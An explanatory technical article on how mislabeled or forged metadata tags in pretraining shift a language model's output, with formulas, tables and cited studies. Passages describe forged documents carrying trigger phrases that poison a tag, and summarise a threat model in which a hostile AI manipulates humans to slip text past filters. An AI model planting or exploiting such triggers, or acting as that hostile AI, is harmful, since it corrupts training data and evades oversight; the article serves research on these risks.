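# How Metadata-Conditioned Pretraining Tolerates Mislabeled Documents

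## What does a metadata tag do in pretraining, and how can it be wrong?

In metadata-conditioned pretraining, a language model trains on documents that each begin with a metadata tag, a short string that gives the document's source, web address, date, quality or author. The model learns to predict the document's text given the tag. After training, a user can put a tag before a prompt to get the kind of text that followed that tag in the training data. For example, Wikipedia's address can produce encyclopedic prose, and a code for product reviews can produce a customer's complaint.

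The method relies on correct tags, but the web crawlers, publishers and automatic classifiers that supply them all make mistakes, and a person with something to gain may forge one. A document is mislabeled if its tag is false, whether by accident or forgery. Few experiments have directly measured how a model's behavior under a tag changes as more mislabeled documents carry that tag, so the answer has to come largely from probability theory and research on related problems.

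### Predicting text with and without a tag

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a language model. The developer cuts a very large body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts the model's parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. The probability of a whole text x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

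p(x) = ∏ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

A model that predicts next tokens well has therefore learned the distribution of its training text, and it can write new text by drawing one token after another. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, added one symbol to the formula, a "control code" c:

p(x | c) = ∏ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, c)

The training procedure stays as it was, but every prediction, including that of the first token, now depends on c.

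Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain the effect with a corpus drawn from two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit. A model without tags has to guess the source f from the text so far, and its prediction is an average over both possibilities, weighted by that guess:

p(next token | text) = Σ p(next token | text, f) · p(f | text)

Suppose the two sources are equally common and a prompt's first sentence is four times as likely on Reddit as on Wikipedia. The guess is then 80% Reddit, and a few more chatty sentences bring it close to 100%, so whoever writes the prompt controls the guess. If the developer instead supplies f as an input and sets it to Wikipedia, the second factor disappears, and the model continues the prompt as Wikipedia text, however chatty the prompt is.

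Castillo and colleagues offer this as a simplified picture, and it assumes that tags are never wrong. A model that has seen Reddit threads tagged as Wikipedia has a reason to keep inferring the source from the text. There is some evidence, though, that tags replace part of what a model would otherwise infer. In experiments on artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with tags were worse than models trained without them at inferring a text's hidden properties from a short prompt, but caught up when prompts were longer.

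### The training template

Most later work starts from the template that Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) use in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. Each training example opens with a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org", followed by an empty line and the document. They keep only the domain name, so every English Wikipedia page has the same tag. They call the method MeCo, for "metadata conditioning then cooldown", and report that it reaches a given benchmark score with less training data.

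Gao and colleagues have the model read the tag but compute the loss, the quantity that training reduces, only on the document's tokens. In preliminary runs, they had found that training on the tag as well slightly hurt later performance. Because the loss excludes the tag, a false tag can affect training only as a condition on the text. Each training step on a mislabeled document makes that document's words more probable given the wrong tag. Including the tag in the loss would not expose the error either, because the tag comes first and the model would learn only how often each tag occurs, not whether it fits the text that follows.

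Gao and colleagues drop the tags for the last 10% of training steps, called the cooldown, and train on plain documents while continuing the same learning-rate schedule. They do this because a model that has seen only tagged text performs poorly without a tag. In their test, it averaged 50.3 on ten benchmarks, against 55.7 for ordinary pretraining. Since no document has a tag during the cooldown, the model learns whatever it associates with correct or incorrect tags in the first 90% of steps.

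Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, use a form of tag dropout for the same purpose. They leave the tag off 10% of the text throughout training, which makes every intermediate version of the model usable without tags. When a document is too long for one training sequence, they split it and repeat the tag on each piece, so a false tag appears once per piece.

### From control codes to current models

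Keskar and colleagues at Salesforce trained CTRL, a language model with 1.63 billion parameters, on 140 gigabytes of text. Every training sequence began with a code for its source, such as Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg or one of 45 Reddit boards. Given the words "A knife", the model wrote a frightening scene under the code Horror and a positive product review under Reviews. For general web pages, the code was the full URL, and invented URLs could also steer the output. Given a CNN URL invented for a story about a US president meeting a British prime minister, the model named the president as Bush when the URL contained 2007, Obama when it contained 2014 and Trump when it contained 2018.

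A code's name can mislead about its content. *BOLD* (2021), a study of bias in generated text, reports that CTRL's codes Opinion and Thought each come from a single Reddit board, so a user who asks for "Opinion" gets text in the style of that board. When Gao and colleagues replaced every web address with a random string, their average benchmark score stayed the same. For that purpose at least, the tags mattered only for how they grouped documents. Keskar and colleagues also stress that CTRL learns only which text goes with which code, not whether the association is true. If so, a misfiled document shapes what the code means just as a correctly filed one does.

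Later researchers changed what goes into the tag. Korbak and colleagues (2023) marked passages as good or bad according to human preferences. Castillo and colleagues built on this by replacing the two marks with 844 features of meaning, which their model reads through a channel separate from the text. *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) puts the address, country and continent before each of about 27 million news articles, so that a model asked, for example, when the school year starts can give the answer for the right country.

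StepFun has also used metadata tags to train a large model. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion parameters, 11 billion of them active for any one token, trained on 17.2 trillion tokens. Each training example begins with a readable string that gives its content type (code, book, paper or web page), language, domain and source. StepFun included this string in the loss for roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens, then excluded it, hypothesizing that the model had by then learned to use the tag.

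### Why the tag has to be right

For many uses, a few wrong tags are only a minor problem. If some Australian articles are tagged as American, the model may occasionally give an American user the wrong month for the start of school. Errors matter more when the user relies on a tag to exclude certain authors.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) argue for such a use in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They treat a language model as a predictor of what text would appear in the world, and they want to use it for demanding work such as research on AI safety. The best explanation of an exceptionally strong game of chess was a pair of exceptional human players in 1990, but a computer by 2022. As AI systems improve and publish more, a model asked for excellent research would likewise predict the output of an AI system, possibly one with hostile aims. Such text could be dangerous even if the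 predicting model is itself weak. They therefore propose to condition the model on human authors.

Metadata tags are one of the tools Hubinger and colleagues propose. If every training document is tagged with its date and web address, a user can ask for a text from a trusted site at a given date, and the model is less likely to produce a parody or an imitation. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that a tag is only an observation about a document, and that someone may have faked it or got it wrong. They advise developers to commit in advance to keeping all training metadata as genuine as they can, and to make that commitment visible to the model. They consider a counterfactual tag in a prompt acceptable, provided false tags never appear in training and the model has learned to predict only its training data. They also suggest inserting tags at random points in the text, so that a developer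 can see which source the model attributes the preceding text to.

They also discuss the related plan of removing all AI-written text from the corpus. They argue that once any such text gets through, the rule "never predict an AI" no longer fits the data, and the model becomes unlikely to learn it. This is true of an exact rule, but it leaves open how much a model's behavior changes when one document in a thousand is misfiled, which is a matter of degree. They add that even a perfect filter might fail, since a hostile AI could get humans to write what it wants.

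They argue for all of this but offer only one observation to support the central worry: GPT-3.5 ended an article it had written on the future of AI with a line crediting "an AI writer". They note that the model's later fine-tuning may have caused this. There is now better evidence for a related premise, that pretraining text about AI shapes how a model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of such text. Extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate of misaligned behavior from 45% to 9%, and the effect persisted, in weaker form, through later training. But the experiment varied what documents said about AI, not who had written them, so it doesn't measure how well an author tag would keep AI-written text separate.

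### Kinds of error

A tag can be wrong, missing or too coarse. Strictly, only a document with a wrong tag is mislabeled, but missing or coarse tags also change what a user gets from the model.

A missing tag doesn't mislabel a document. If tags go missing at random, the documents that keep them are still a representative sample, and the tag just has fewer examples. If they go missing selectively, say because older pages lack bylines, the tag comes to represent recent writing. Developers sometimes remove tags on purpose. In one variant, Gao and colleagues kept the address for the most frequent 0.2% of sites, which held about 42% of the text, and replaced all others with "unknown". "Unknown" then becomes a tag itself, covering a very mixed set of documents.

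A tag can be accurate but too coarse to separate the documents a user wants to tell apart. Gao and colleagues tried the suffix "org" alone, which groups an encyclopedia with every charity and hobby club that has a .org address. How fine a tag should be depends partly on its purpose. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that only fine-grained tags speed up training, but even a full web address is too coarse for a user who wants text by human authors. A newspaper's address may be correct on every page even though a language model wrote some of the articles. The user would be wrong to assume that an address showing where an article was published also shows who wrote it.

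Wrong tags differ in which documents they fall on, and this decides what the misfiled documents look like.

- Random errors strike every document with the same probability. A faulty database operation that scrambles one record in a hundred produces errors of this type.
- Class-dependent errors depend on the true kind of the document. A publishing system that puts a staff member's name on every article will give AI drafts a human byline, and will never do the reverse.
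- Content-dependent errors depend on the text itself. Fan and colleagues use quality scores from a classifier that had learned from 450,000 web pages scored by another language model, Llama 3, along with topic and format labels that also come from classifiers. Such tags are predictions, and they tend to fail on borderline texts.
- In a forged document a person has chosen the false tag deliberately, and often the text along with it.

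Under the first two types of error, the AI-written documents that end up under a human tag are a representative sample of AI writing. Under content-dependent error, they are the most human-looking AI documents, so they are more similar to the text that belongs under the tag and harder to find. Forged documents need not resemble anything else in the corpus, and their author may intend them to affect the model only when a particular phrase, called a trigger, appears in the prompt. How easy forgery is depends on who writes the tag. A crawler records the address from which it fetched a page, so forging the address requires control of the site or the dataset, but a page's owner can type any byline or date.

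### Flip rate and contamination share

Two numbers describe how common wrong tags are, and they can differ by a large factor. The flip rate, ρ, is the share of documents of one kind that receive another kind's tag. The contamination share, η, is the share of documents with a given tag that do not belong under it. A data team that audits its labeling process usually learns something about ρ, but what a model learns under a tag depends on η, because it trains on the documents with that tag.

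Take a corpus of a million documents. Of these, 50,000, or 5%, are the work of trusted human authors and have the right tag. The other 950,000 should not have it, but 1% of them, 9,500 documents, get it by mistake. The tag now covers 59,500 documents, and η = 9,500 / 59,500, about 16%. More than 99% of the documents in this corpus have correct treatment, and still nearly one in six under the trusted tag is an intruder. The same effect makes most positive results of a good medical test false when the disease is rare. In general, if g is the share of the corpus that is genuine and correctly tagged, and the flip rate applies to all the rest,

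η = ρ(1 − g) / (g + ρ(1 − g))

| Genuine share of the corpus (g) | η at ρ = 0.1% | η at ρ = 1% | η at ρ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 5% | 2% | 16% | 49% |
| 0.5% | 17% | 67% | 91% |

When half the corpus belongs under the tag, η and the flip rate are nearly equal. For a rare tag, η exceeds the flip rate, and tags for specially trusted authors will usually be rare. If 5% of the corpus belongs under the tag, keeping η at 1% requires a flip rate near 0.05%, or one error in about 1,900 documents.

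The same error rate also affects the two tags unequally. Suppose the 1% error runs both ways, so that 500 of the 50,000 trusted documents get the tag meant for everything else. The contamination share is still about 16% for the trusted tag, but it is only about 0.05% for the other tag, which covers some 940,000 documents. The two shares differ by a factor of about 300.

Missing tags also raise η. If half of the trusted documents in the first example have no tag, the tag covers 9,500 mislabeled documents and only 25,000 genuine ones, so η rises to about 28% even though no more documents are mislabeled. Length has a similar effect because training loss is computed over tokens. If the mislabeled documents are twice as long as the genuine ones, they make up 16% of the documents under the tag but about 28% of the text.

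When tags are web addresses, many of them cover few documents. In the corpus that Gao and colleagues used, only the top 2% of addresses had more than about 100 documents each, and the rest together held roughly a third of the text. If ten documents are wrongly tagged with an address that has a hundred genuine ones, that address has a contamination share of 9%, but the flip rate over the whole corpus would round to zero.

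## How far should behavior move as the share of wrong tags rises?

In the earlier example, a 1% flip rate gave the trusted tag a contamination share of 16%. With unlimited data and a large enough model, 16% of the texts that the model writes under this tag will be of the misfiled kind. This follows from the mixture law, under which a model given a tag reproduces the true and misfiled documents in the proportions 1−η and η, where η is the contamination share. The law is derived from what pretraining optimizes, not measured, and real training breaks its assumptions in several ways.

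### The mixture law

Let p be the distribution of the documents that belong under a tag, and q the distribution of the misfiled ones. The documents that carry the tag then follow the distribution

p̃(x) = (1 − η) p(x) + η q(x)

Pretraining lowers the average of −log m(x), where m(x) is the probability that the model gives to document x after reading the tag. This average is the sum of the entropy of p̃, which no model can change, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p̃ and m, a measure of mismatch that is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The loss is therefore lowest when m equals p̃. Because the true and the misfiled documents open with the same tag, the loss does not favor the true ones.

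Most of this argument has already been published, in works that are not about metadata tags. Statisticians call the formula Huber's contamination model, after Peter Huber, who proposed it in 1964. *Sharp Inequalities between Total Variation and Hellinger Distances for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) uses it with an arbitrary q. *Label-Noise Robust Diffusion Models* (Na, Kim and colleagues, 2024) derives the same mixture for image generators trained on wrongly labeled pictures. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) represents a language model as a weighted sum over the sources of its training text.

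Robust statistics also has a different aim from ordinary pretraining. The estimators in *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (2015) are meant to recover p despite the contamination, whereas ordinary pretraining fits the contaminated distribution.

To get from texts to behavior, give every text a score from 0 to 1 for some property, such as whether it contains an insult. If the true documents average B_p and the misfiled ones B_q, the average under the tag is

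B(η) = B_p + η (B_q − B_p)

This requires only the linearity of averages, as Wolf and colleagues point out for their own two-part mixture. The change is linear in η, so going from no contamination to 1% moves behavior exactly as far as going from 29% to 30%. Under this law, there is no threshold below which wrong tags have no effect. Since B_q − B_p is at most 1, the change never exceeds η.

That limit holds for every behavior at once. Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities two distributions give to any one event. A proof in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) implies that contamination moves a distribution by η times the total variation distance between p and q, which is at most η. By the same reasoning, cutting the contamination share from 10% to 4% changes the frequency of any behavior by at most 6 percentage points.

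Suppose that 2% of the human-written documents under a tag end with a summary, and that 60% of the AI-written documents misfiled there do. Suppose also that insults appear in 0.01% of the correctly tagged documents and in 50% of the misfiled ones.

| Contamination share (η) | Texts ending with a summary | Texts with an insult | Largest possible change in any behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 0.01% | none |
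| 1% | 2.6% | 0.5% | 1 point |
| 10% | 7.8% | 5.0% | 10 points |
| 30% | 19.4% | 15.0% | 30 points |

The limit applies to the change in percentage points, so the relative increase can still be large for a rare behavior. At a contamination share of 1%, summaries become slightly more common, but insults become about fifty times as common. If a behavior should almost never occur, nearly all the cases a user sees will come from the mislabeled documents.

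Each text the model writes also keeps to one style throughout. When 10% of the documents under a tag are mislabeled artificial text, on average nine in ten outputs resemble the correctly tagged documents and one in ten resembles the mislabeled ones. A user who reads three or four samples may see nothing wrong.

All of this applies to text sampled at the model's own probabilities. Always taking the most probable continuation can give a very different result, which is one reason classifiers tolerate wrong labels better than generators do.

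### Two tags that contaminate each other

A developer may care less about the level of a behavior under one tag than about the contrast between two, say "human" and "AI". Suppose the tags are equally common and each document has the same chance ρ of receiving the wrong one. Both tags then have a contamination share of ρ, and the documents misfiled under each are a fair sample of the other kind:

- under "human": (1 − ρ) p + ρ q
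- under "AI": (1 − ρ) q + ρ p

Subtracting one line from the other gives (1 − 2ρ)(p − q), so flipped tags multiply the difference between the tags by 1 − 2ρ for every behavior. At a flip rate of 10%, the difference falls to 80% of its original size. In the example above, summaries would end 7.8% of the texts under "human" and 54.2% of those under "AI". That gap is 46.4 points, compared with 58 if all the tags were correct. At a flip rate of 50% the tags carry no information, and above 50% their meanings swap.

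Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, prove a more general version. They study whether a classifier treats two groups alike when some people's group membership is recorded wrongly. If shares α and β of the two recorded groups are wrong, the measured difference in treatment is the true difference multiplied by 1 − α − β, which becomes 1 − 2ρ when both shares equal ρ. The general formula matters when one tag is rare. In the earlier corpus, when the 1% error ran both ways, about 16% of the trusted tags and 0.05% of the other tags were wrong, so the difference falls to about 84% of its true size. With two equally common tags and the same flip rate, it would be 98%.

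As long as α + β stays below 1, wrong tags shrink the contrast but don't reverse it. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) makes a similar assumption about noisy training labels, that a majority are correct on average. It also assumes that neither true distribution contains the other as a component, because otherwise nobody could tell contamination from natural overlap.

### How a prompt changes the proportions

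Users seldom supply a tag alone. They add a prompt, and the prompt is evidence about which documents to imitate. Let L be the likelihood ratio, q(c)/p(c): how many times more probable the prompt c is among the misfiled documents than among the true ones. By Bayes' rule, the misfiled documents then get the weight

w = ηL / (1 − η + ηL)

Counting documents gives the same result. Suppose a tag covers a million documents, and 10,000 of them are misfiled. Suppose also that one in 100 misfiled documents opens with the words of the prompt, but only one in 100,000 correctly filed documents does. About 100 misfiled and 10 correctly filed documents then open that way. A model that continues the prompt the way those documents do will follow a misfiled one 91% of the time, although only 1% of the documents under the tag are misfiled.

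| Likelihood ratio of the prompt (L) | w at η = 0.1% | w at η = 1% | w at η = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1% | 9% | 53% |
| 100 | 9% | 50% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 91% | 99% |

If a prompt is equally likely in correctly tagged and misfiled documents, the weight w of the misfiled documents given that prompt equals their overall share, η. If the prompt is more typical of correctly tagged documents, w is smaller than η. If it is more typical of misfiled documents, w is larger than η, so behavior can move by more than η, up to a limit of w.

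Wolf and colleagues give the same weight for a language model made of two components. Na and colleagues derive it for diffusion models, which start from pure noise and remove it in steps to produce an image. In their two-class example, 20% of the items under a label belong to the other class. While the image is still mostly noise, the weight of the other class stays near 20% almost everywhere. Near the end, the weight is close to 0 or 1 because the image shows which class it belongs to. A language model goes through the same change as its text grows, because each sentence it writes adds to the evidence for the next.

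The likelihood ratio can grow quickly with prompt length. If each sentence of a prompt is four times as probable among the misfiled documents, and the sentences count as independent evidence, two sentences give L = 16 and five give L = 1,024. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) builds a theory on this kind of growth. In this theory, a language model infers a hidden "concept" behind its prompt and averages its predictions over the concepts that remain plausible. The wrong concepts lose weight exponentially as the prompt gains examples, provided the examples are distinctive enough. The proofs, like the mixture law, assume that the model fits its pretraining distribution exactly.

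A single prompt can reach 91% even though the average change is only 1%. The average of w over the openings of all documents under the tag is exactly η, so prompts with a very high weight must be rare. At most one in a thousand openings of true documents can have a likelihood ratio of 1,000 or more. Such a prompt therefore rarely comes up by chance in ordinary use of a tag, but a forger can choose a phrase that ordinary text hardly contains. However, users don't draw their prompts from the tag's documents. If many of them write in a way that resembles the misfiled text, the average drift they see will exceed η.

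### The tag's authority

Logarithms turn the prompt-weight formula into a simple subtraction:

log (w / (1 − w)) = log L − log ((1 − η) / η)

The last term is the tag's authority, the amount of evidence a prompt must supply before the continuation is as likely to follow the mislabeled documents as the correctly labeled ones. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. One nat of evidence multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7, and equals about 1.44 bits.

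| Contamination share (η) | Authority | Likelihood ratio that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 nats | 9 |
| 1% | 4.6 nats | 99 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 nats | 999 |

A sentence that is four times as probable among the misfiled documents as among the correctly tagged ones supplies 1.4 nats of evidence that the tag is wrong. If 1% of the documents with a tag are misfiled, it takes a little over three such sentences to make the tag as likely to be wrong as right. If 0.1% are misfiled, it takes about five. Each tenfold reduction in the misfiled share adds only 2.3 nats to the evidence needed, which is less than two sentences' worth. Only a tag that is never wrong can withstand any amount of contrary evidence, and Castillo and colleagues describe this case when they let the tag determine the source however chatty the prompt is.

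The tag's authority depends on how common trusted documents are as well as on how often the tag is wrong. In the corpus where trusted authors wrote 5% of documents and 1% of the rest were tagged by mistake, a model without tags would start from odds of 19 to 1 against a trusted author, or −2.9 nats. With the tag, the odds before the user types anything are about 5 to 1 in favor, or +1.7 nats. The tag contributes 4.6 nats, the logarithm of 100, because a trusted document was 100 times as likely to receive it as any other. The flip rate determines this contribution, but more than half of it only offsets the rarity of trusted authors.

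For two equally common tags, each flipped to the other at rate ρ, the authority is log((1−ρ)/ρ). In Lamy and colleagues' work on privacy, where a data owner flips people's group labels on purpose, the same expression limits how much a published label can reveal about a person's true group.

Adding up evidence in this way has some experimental support from work on activation steering, in which a developer adds a vector to a model's internal activations to bring out a persona. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models steering as a constant shift in the persona's log-odds, which combines with the evidence in the prompt. A metadata tag would act the same way if the formula is right, but the experiments did not involve tags.

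*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* found that models trained with tags are weak with short prompts, so a short prompt might change such a model's behavior less than the formula predicts. This is conjecture, because the tags in those experiments were always correct and the researchers tested the models without tags.

### Where the assumptions can fail

The derivation assumes unlimited data, a model with enough capacity to fit it, no memorization of single documents, no generalization beyond what the mislabeled documents contain, and tagging errors spread evenly across the content. Any of these assumptions can fail, and the failures don't all change the result in the same direction.

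Suppose each document under a tag has a 1% chance of being misfiled. A tag with only 100 documents then has a 37% chance of containing no misfiled documents, and otherwise at least 1% of its documents are misfiled. A model also can't learn a whole distribution from 100 documents. It has to draw on similar tags and on text in general, so its behavior under a rare tag partly reflects documents without that tag.

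Even for a common tag, training puts little pressure on the model to get η exactly right. Suppose the two kinds of document are easy to tell apart, and the model gives the misfiled kind a weight of 0.01% where 1% would be correct. This mistake adds 4.6 nats to the loss on each misfiled document but slightly lowers the loss on correctly tagged ones, so the average loss rises by less than 0.04 nats per document. By comparison, a document of a thousand tokens at two nats each has a total loss of 2,000 nats. A model could therefore finish training with an estimate of a small contamination share that is much too high or too low.

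In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found a threshold, whereas the mixture law has none. They mixed invented biographies into educational web text and tested how many of the facts a model could recall. Models with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing while biographies made up 10% to 25% of the mix, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. Models with 410 million parameters, trained on a larger set of biographies, stayed near zero up to 30% and reached 80% accuracy at 40%. Longer training hardly helped. At a share of 20%, the smaller model saw each biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost none. Gu and colleagues argue that a model with limited capacity stores whatever lowers its loss most, and that below a certain share, storing the biographies lowers the loss less than using that capacity for the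 web text.

A small set of misfiled documents full of facts found nowhere else might go unlearned for the same reason, but that doesn't mean ordinary errors will go unlearned too. If AI-written articles are common elsewhere in the corpus under their own tag, the model has already learned how to write them. It only has to learn how often they appear under the human tag, which should take little capacity. The threshold also fell as models grew, so a share too small to affect a small test model could still affect a large one.

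A model that has memorized a misfiled document word for word can recite it when a prompt repeats its opening. Such a prompt has a very large likelihood ratio, so the weight w is close to 1 however small η is. The prompt-weight formula covers this case, but an ideal model would write new text like the document instead of reciting it. Duplicates make recitation more likely, and a misfiled document that occurs ten times in the corpus counts ten times toward η.

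Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether language models reproduce contradictory answers in proportion to their frequency. Each of 5,000 mathematical problems appeared twice in the training text, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of all the wrong solutions his error generator could produce. A model that matched the training frequencies exactly would give the correct solution 50%.

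When the wrong answers followed one consistent false rule, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solutions 48.8% of the probability, or 49.3% when both solutions were equally long. When the errors were random, it gave the correct solutions 59.0%, so the errors got 41% although they made up half of the data. Krestnikov suspected that correct answers gain because they are easier to compress, but two experiments designed to show this failed. A consistent false rule that was built differently also got less than half of the probability, with 55.6% going to the correct answers, so consistency alone doesn't decide the outcome. His smallest models were poor tests of any law, because even after training without a false rule, a model with 3.5 million parameters put about a third of the probability on strings that had never occurred.

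These experiments used no tags, and the main comparison tested only a 50% share, so they check proportionality at one point rather than across the range of shares. They do suggest that misfiled documents with consistent habits, such as writing by another author or AI system, affect behavior in proportion to their share, because they resemble the false rule. Scrambled records are more like the random errors and may have less effect than their share would predict.

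A model can also generalize a behavior beyond the mislabeled texts. Tice and colleagues changed how often models misbehaved by adding documents about AI. In the same way, a few AI-written texts under a human tag might change what the model associates with the tag as a whole. The mixture law doesn't rule out such effects, but we can't estimate their size from the share of wrong tags.

Na and colleagues derive their mixture by assuming that the chance of a wrong label depends only on a document's true class. If it also depends on the text, the mixture law still holds, but q must describe the documents that were actually mislabeled rather than their source as a whole. For example, if a detector misses mainly the most human-looking AI articles, a prediction based on average AI writing would overstate the change in behavior. The factor 1 − 2ρ also fails, because the mislabeled documents are no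 longer representative of their classes.

Clustering also concentrates the damage on particular subjects. Suppose a tag covers 10,000 documents, of which 100 are misfiled, and all 100 are about vaccines. If the tag also covers 100 genuine documents on vaccines, half of its documents on that subject are misfiled. A prompt about vaccines then has a likelihood ratio of 99 and gives the misfiled documents a weight of 50%, while prompts on other subjects show no change. In a related experiment, Krestnikov let a feature of each problem determine which wrong answer appeared with it. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the share of correct answers fell from 5 points above proportionality to 7 points below it when the feature was learnable.

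## Why do classifiers survive label noise that conditional generators do not?

Researchers have trained accurate image classifiers on data in which wrong labels far outnumbered right ones. This can work because a classifier only has to name the most likely label for an image, and random errors often leave that answer unchanged. A conditional generator, such as a language model writing under a metadata tag, instead reproduces the whole range of examples that carried the tag, including the misfiled ones. The classifier results are therefore consistent with the mixture law, under which every misfiled document changes what a model writes.

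### Random and malicious noise

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, asked how a learner can find a yes-or-no rule when some of the recorded answers are wrong. Their example is a customs official who searches travelers in order to learn what smugglers look like. Suppose each search gives the wrong verdict with probability ρ, whoever the traveler is. A candidate rule that is wrong about a share d of travelers then disagrees with the recorded verdicts at the rate

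ρ + d(1 − 2ρ)

The correct rule has d = 0 and disagrees at the rate ρ. As long as ρ is below one half, every other rule disagrees more often, so the official can pick the rule with the fewest disagreements. With enough searches, that rule will be as accurate as anyone wants, so random noise only increases the number of examples needed. Telling two rates apart takes a number of examples proportional to one over the square of the gap between them, so the number needed grows with 1/(1 − 2ρ)². At a flip rate of 10% the official needs about 1.6 times as many searches as with perfect verdicts, at 40% 25 times as many, and at 49% 2,500 times as many, while at 50% the verdicts contain no information.

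When labels flip between two equally common tags at a rate ρ below 1/2, the gap between the tags shrinks to 1 − 2ρ of its original size. A classifier can tolerate this because its choice of tag depends only on the gap's direction, which stays the same. A model that generates text under a tag reproduces the smaller gap, and more data with the same flip rate won't restore it.

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied the worst case. With probability β, an adversary can choose both the input and its label. The adversary knows the correct rule and the learner's internal state, and has unlimited computing power. To reach an error rate of ε, the learner needs β to be below ε/(1 + ε). *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* points out that this limit holds no matter how much data the learner has.

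Suppose two rules disagree about a share ε of travelers, and an adversary controls a share β of the examples. Uncorrupted examples of those travelers make up (1 − β)ε of the data. If the adversary adds equally many examples of the same travelers with the opposite verdict, the data fit both rules equally well. This requires β = (1 − β)ε, or β = ε/(1 + ε). A learner that needs 99% accuracy can therefore tolerate adversarial corruption in less than 1% of its examples.

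*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) reports that learners can overcome random noise at any rate below one half, but adversarial noise keeps their error from falling below roughly the noise rate. A generator has a similar limit even without an adversary, because under the mixture law a tag with 10% misfiled documents yields 10% wrong texts. By comparison, a classifier whose examples are 10% malicious can't count on an error below 11%. These theorems concern learners that predict a label from an example, so they don't directly apply to a model that generates a text from a tag. Still, the comparison suggests that ordinary filing errors harm a generator about as much as an attack harms a classifier.

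### A hundred random labels for each correct one

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, tested how much random label noise image classifiers tolerate by adding more and more randomly labeled images to a fixed set of correctly labeled ones. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a convolutional network still classified 91% of test images correctly after training with 100 random labels for each correct one. Since a random label is right one time in ten, about 11 of every 101 labels were correct, compared with 10.1 if all had been random. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy was 85% with ten random labels per correct one. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the true class was among the network's top five guesses for 70% of test images with five random labels per correct one.

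These results depended on having enough correct labels. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, Rolnick and colleagues needed about 2,000 correct labels with 10 noisy labels per correct one, and about 10,000 with 50. Adding noisy labels without removing correct ones also helped. In a real corpus, a wrong tag usually replaces a right one, and they found that losing correct labels does more harm than gaining wrong ones. They stress that they tested only non-adversarial errors.

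The 2017 networks were small, but language models show the same tolerance when they act as classifiers. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports on models trained on data with flipped labels to classify reviews as positive or negative.

| Flipped labels | GPT-2 accuracy | Qwen2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.3% | 94.4% |
| 20% | 90.7% | 90.7% |
| 30% | 88.8% | 81.6% |
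| 40% | 75.5% | 57.7% |

With 20% of the labels flipped, GPT-2 lost less than one point as a classifier. The tolerance faded as the flip rate approached one half, where learning requires far more data according to Angluin and Laird's analysis. GPT-2 is the same kind of model that generates text, so the tolerance comes from the classification task rather than the architecture.

### Choosing the top label and sampling

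Suppose there are K classes and each label is wrong with probability e, with the wrong labels spread evenly over the other K − 1 classes. For a given image, the right label then has a probability of 1 − e, and each wrong label has e/(K − 1). The right label remains the most frequent as long as

e < (K − 1)/K

When wrong labels are spread evenly across the other classes, a classifier with enough data gives the same answers as one trained on perfect labels, as long as the share of wrong labels is below a limit. The limit is 50% for two classes, 90% for ten and 99.9% for a thousand. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe et al., 2022) proves that certain deep networks tolerate evenly spread noise up to this theoretical limit.

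In the hardest MNIST test, 89% of the labels were wrong, just under the limit of 90%. An ideal classifier trained on those labels would give the right digit a probability of 10.9% and each of the other nine digits 9.9%. The same classifier would always be right if it reported the most probable digit, but right only 11% of the time if it drew a digit at random from those probabilities.

Language models normally write by drawing tokens at random in this way. A developer could instead take the most probable token at every step, but that protects text less reliably than it protects a classification. An image has one right label, so all the correct examples support the same answer, whereas good texts differ from the first word on. Suppose that 10% of the documents under a tag are misfiled. Half of these open with the same word and the rest with many different ones, while no word opens more than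 4% of the true documents. The word shared by half the misfiled documents then opens at least 5% of everything under the tag, and the next most common word at most about 3.6%. Always choosing the most probable token would therefore start every text with the misfiled documents' most common opening word.

### A numerical test with image generators

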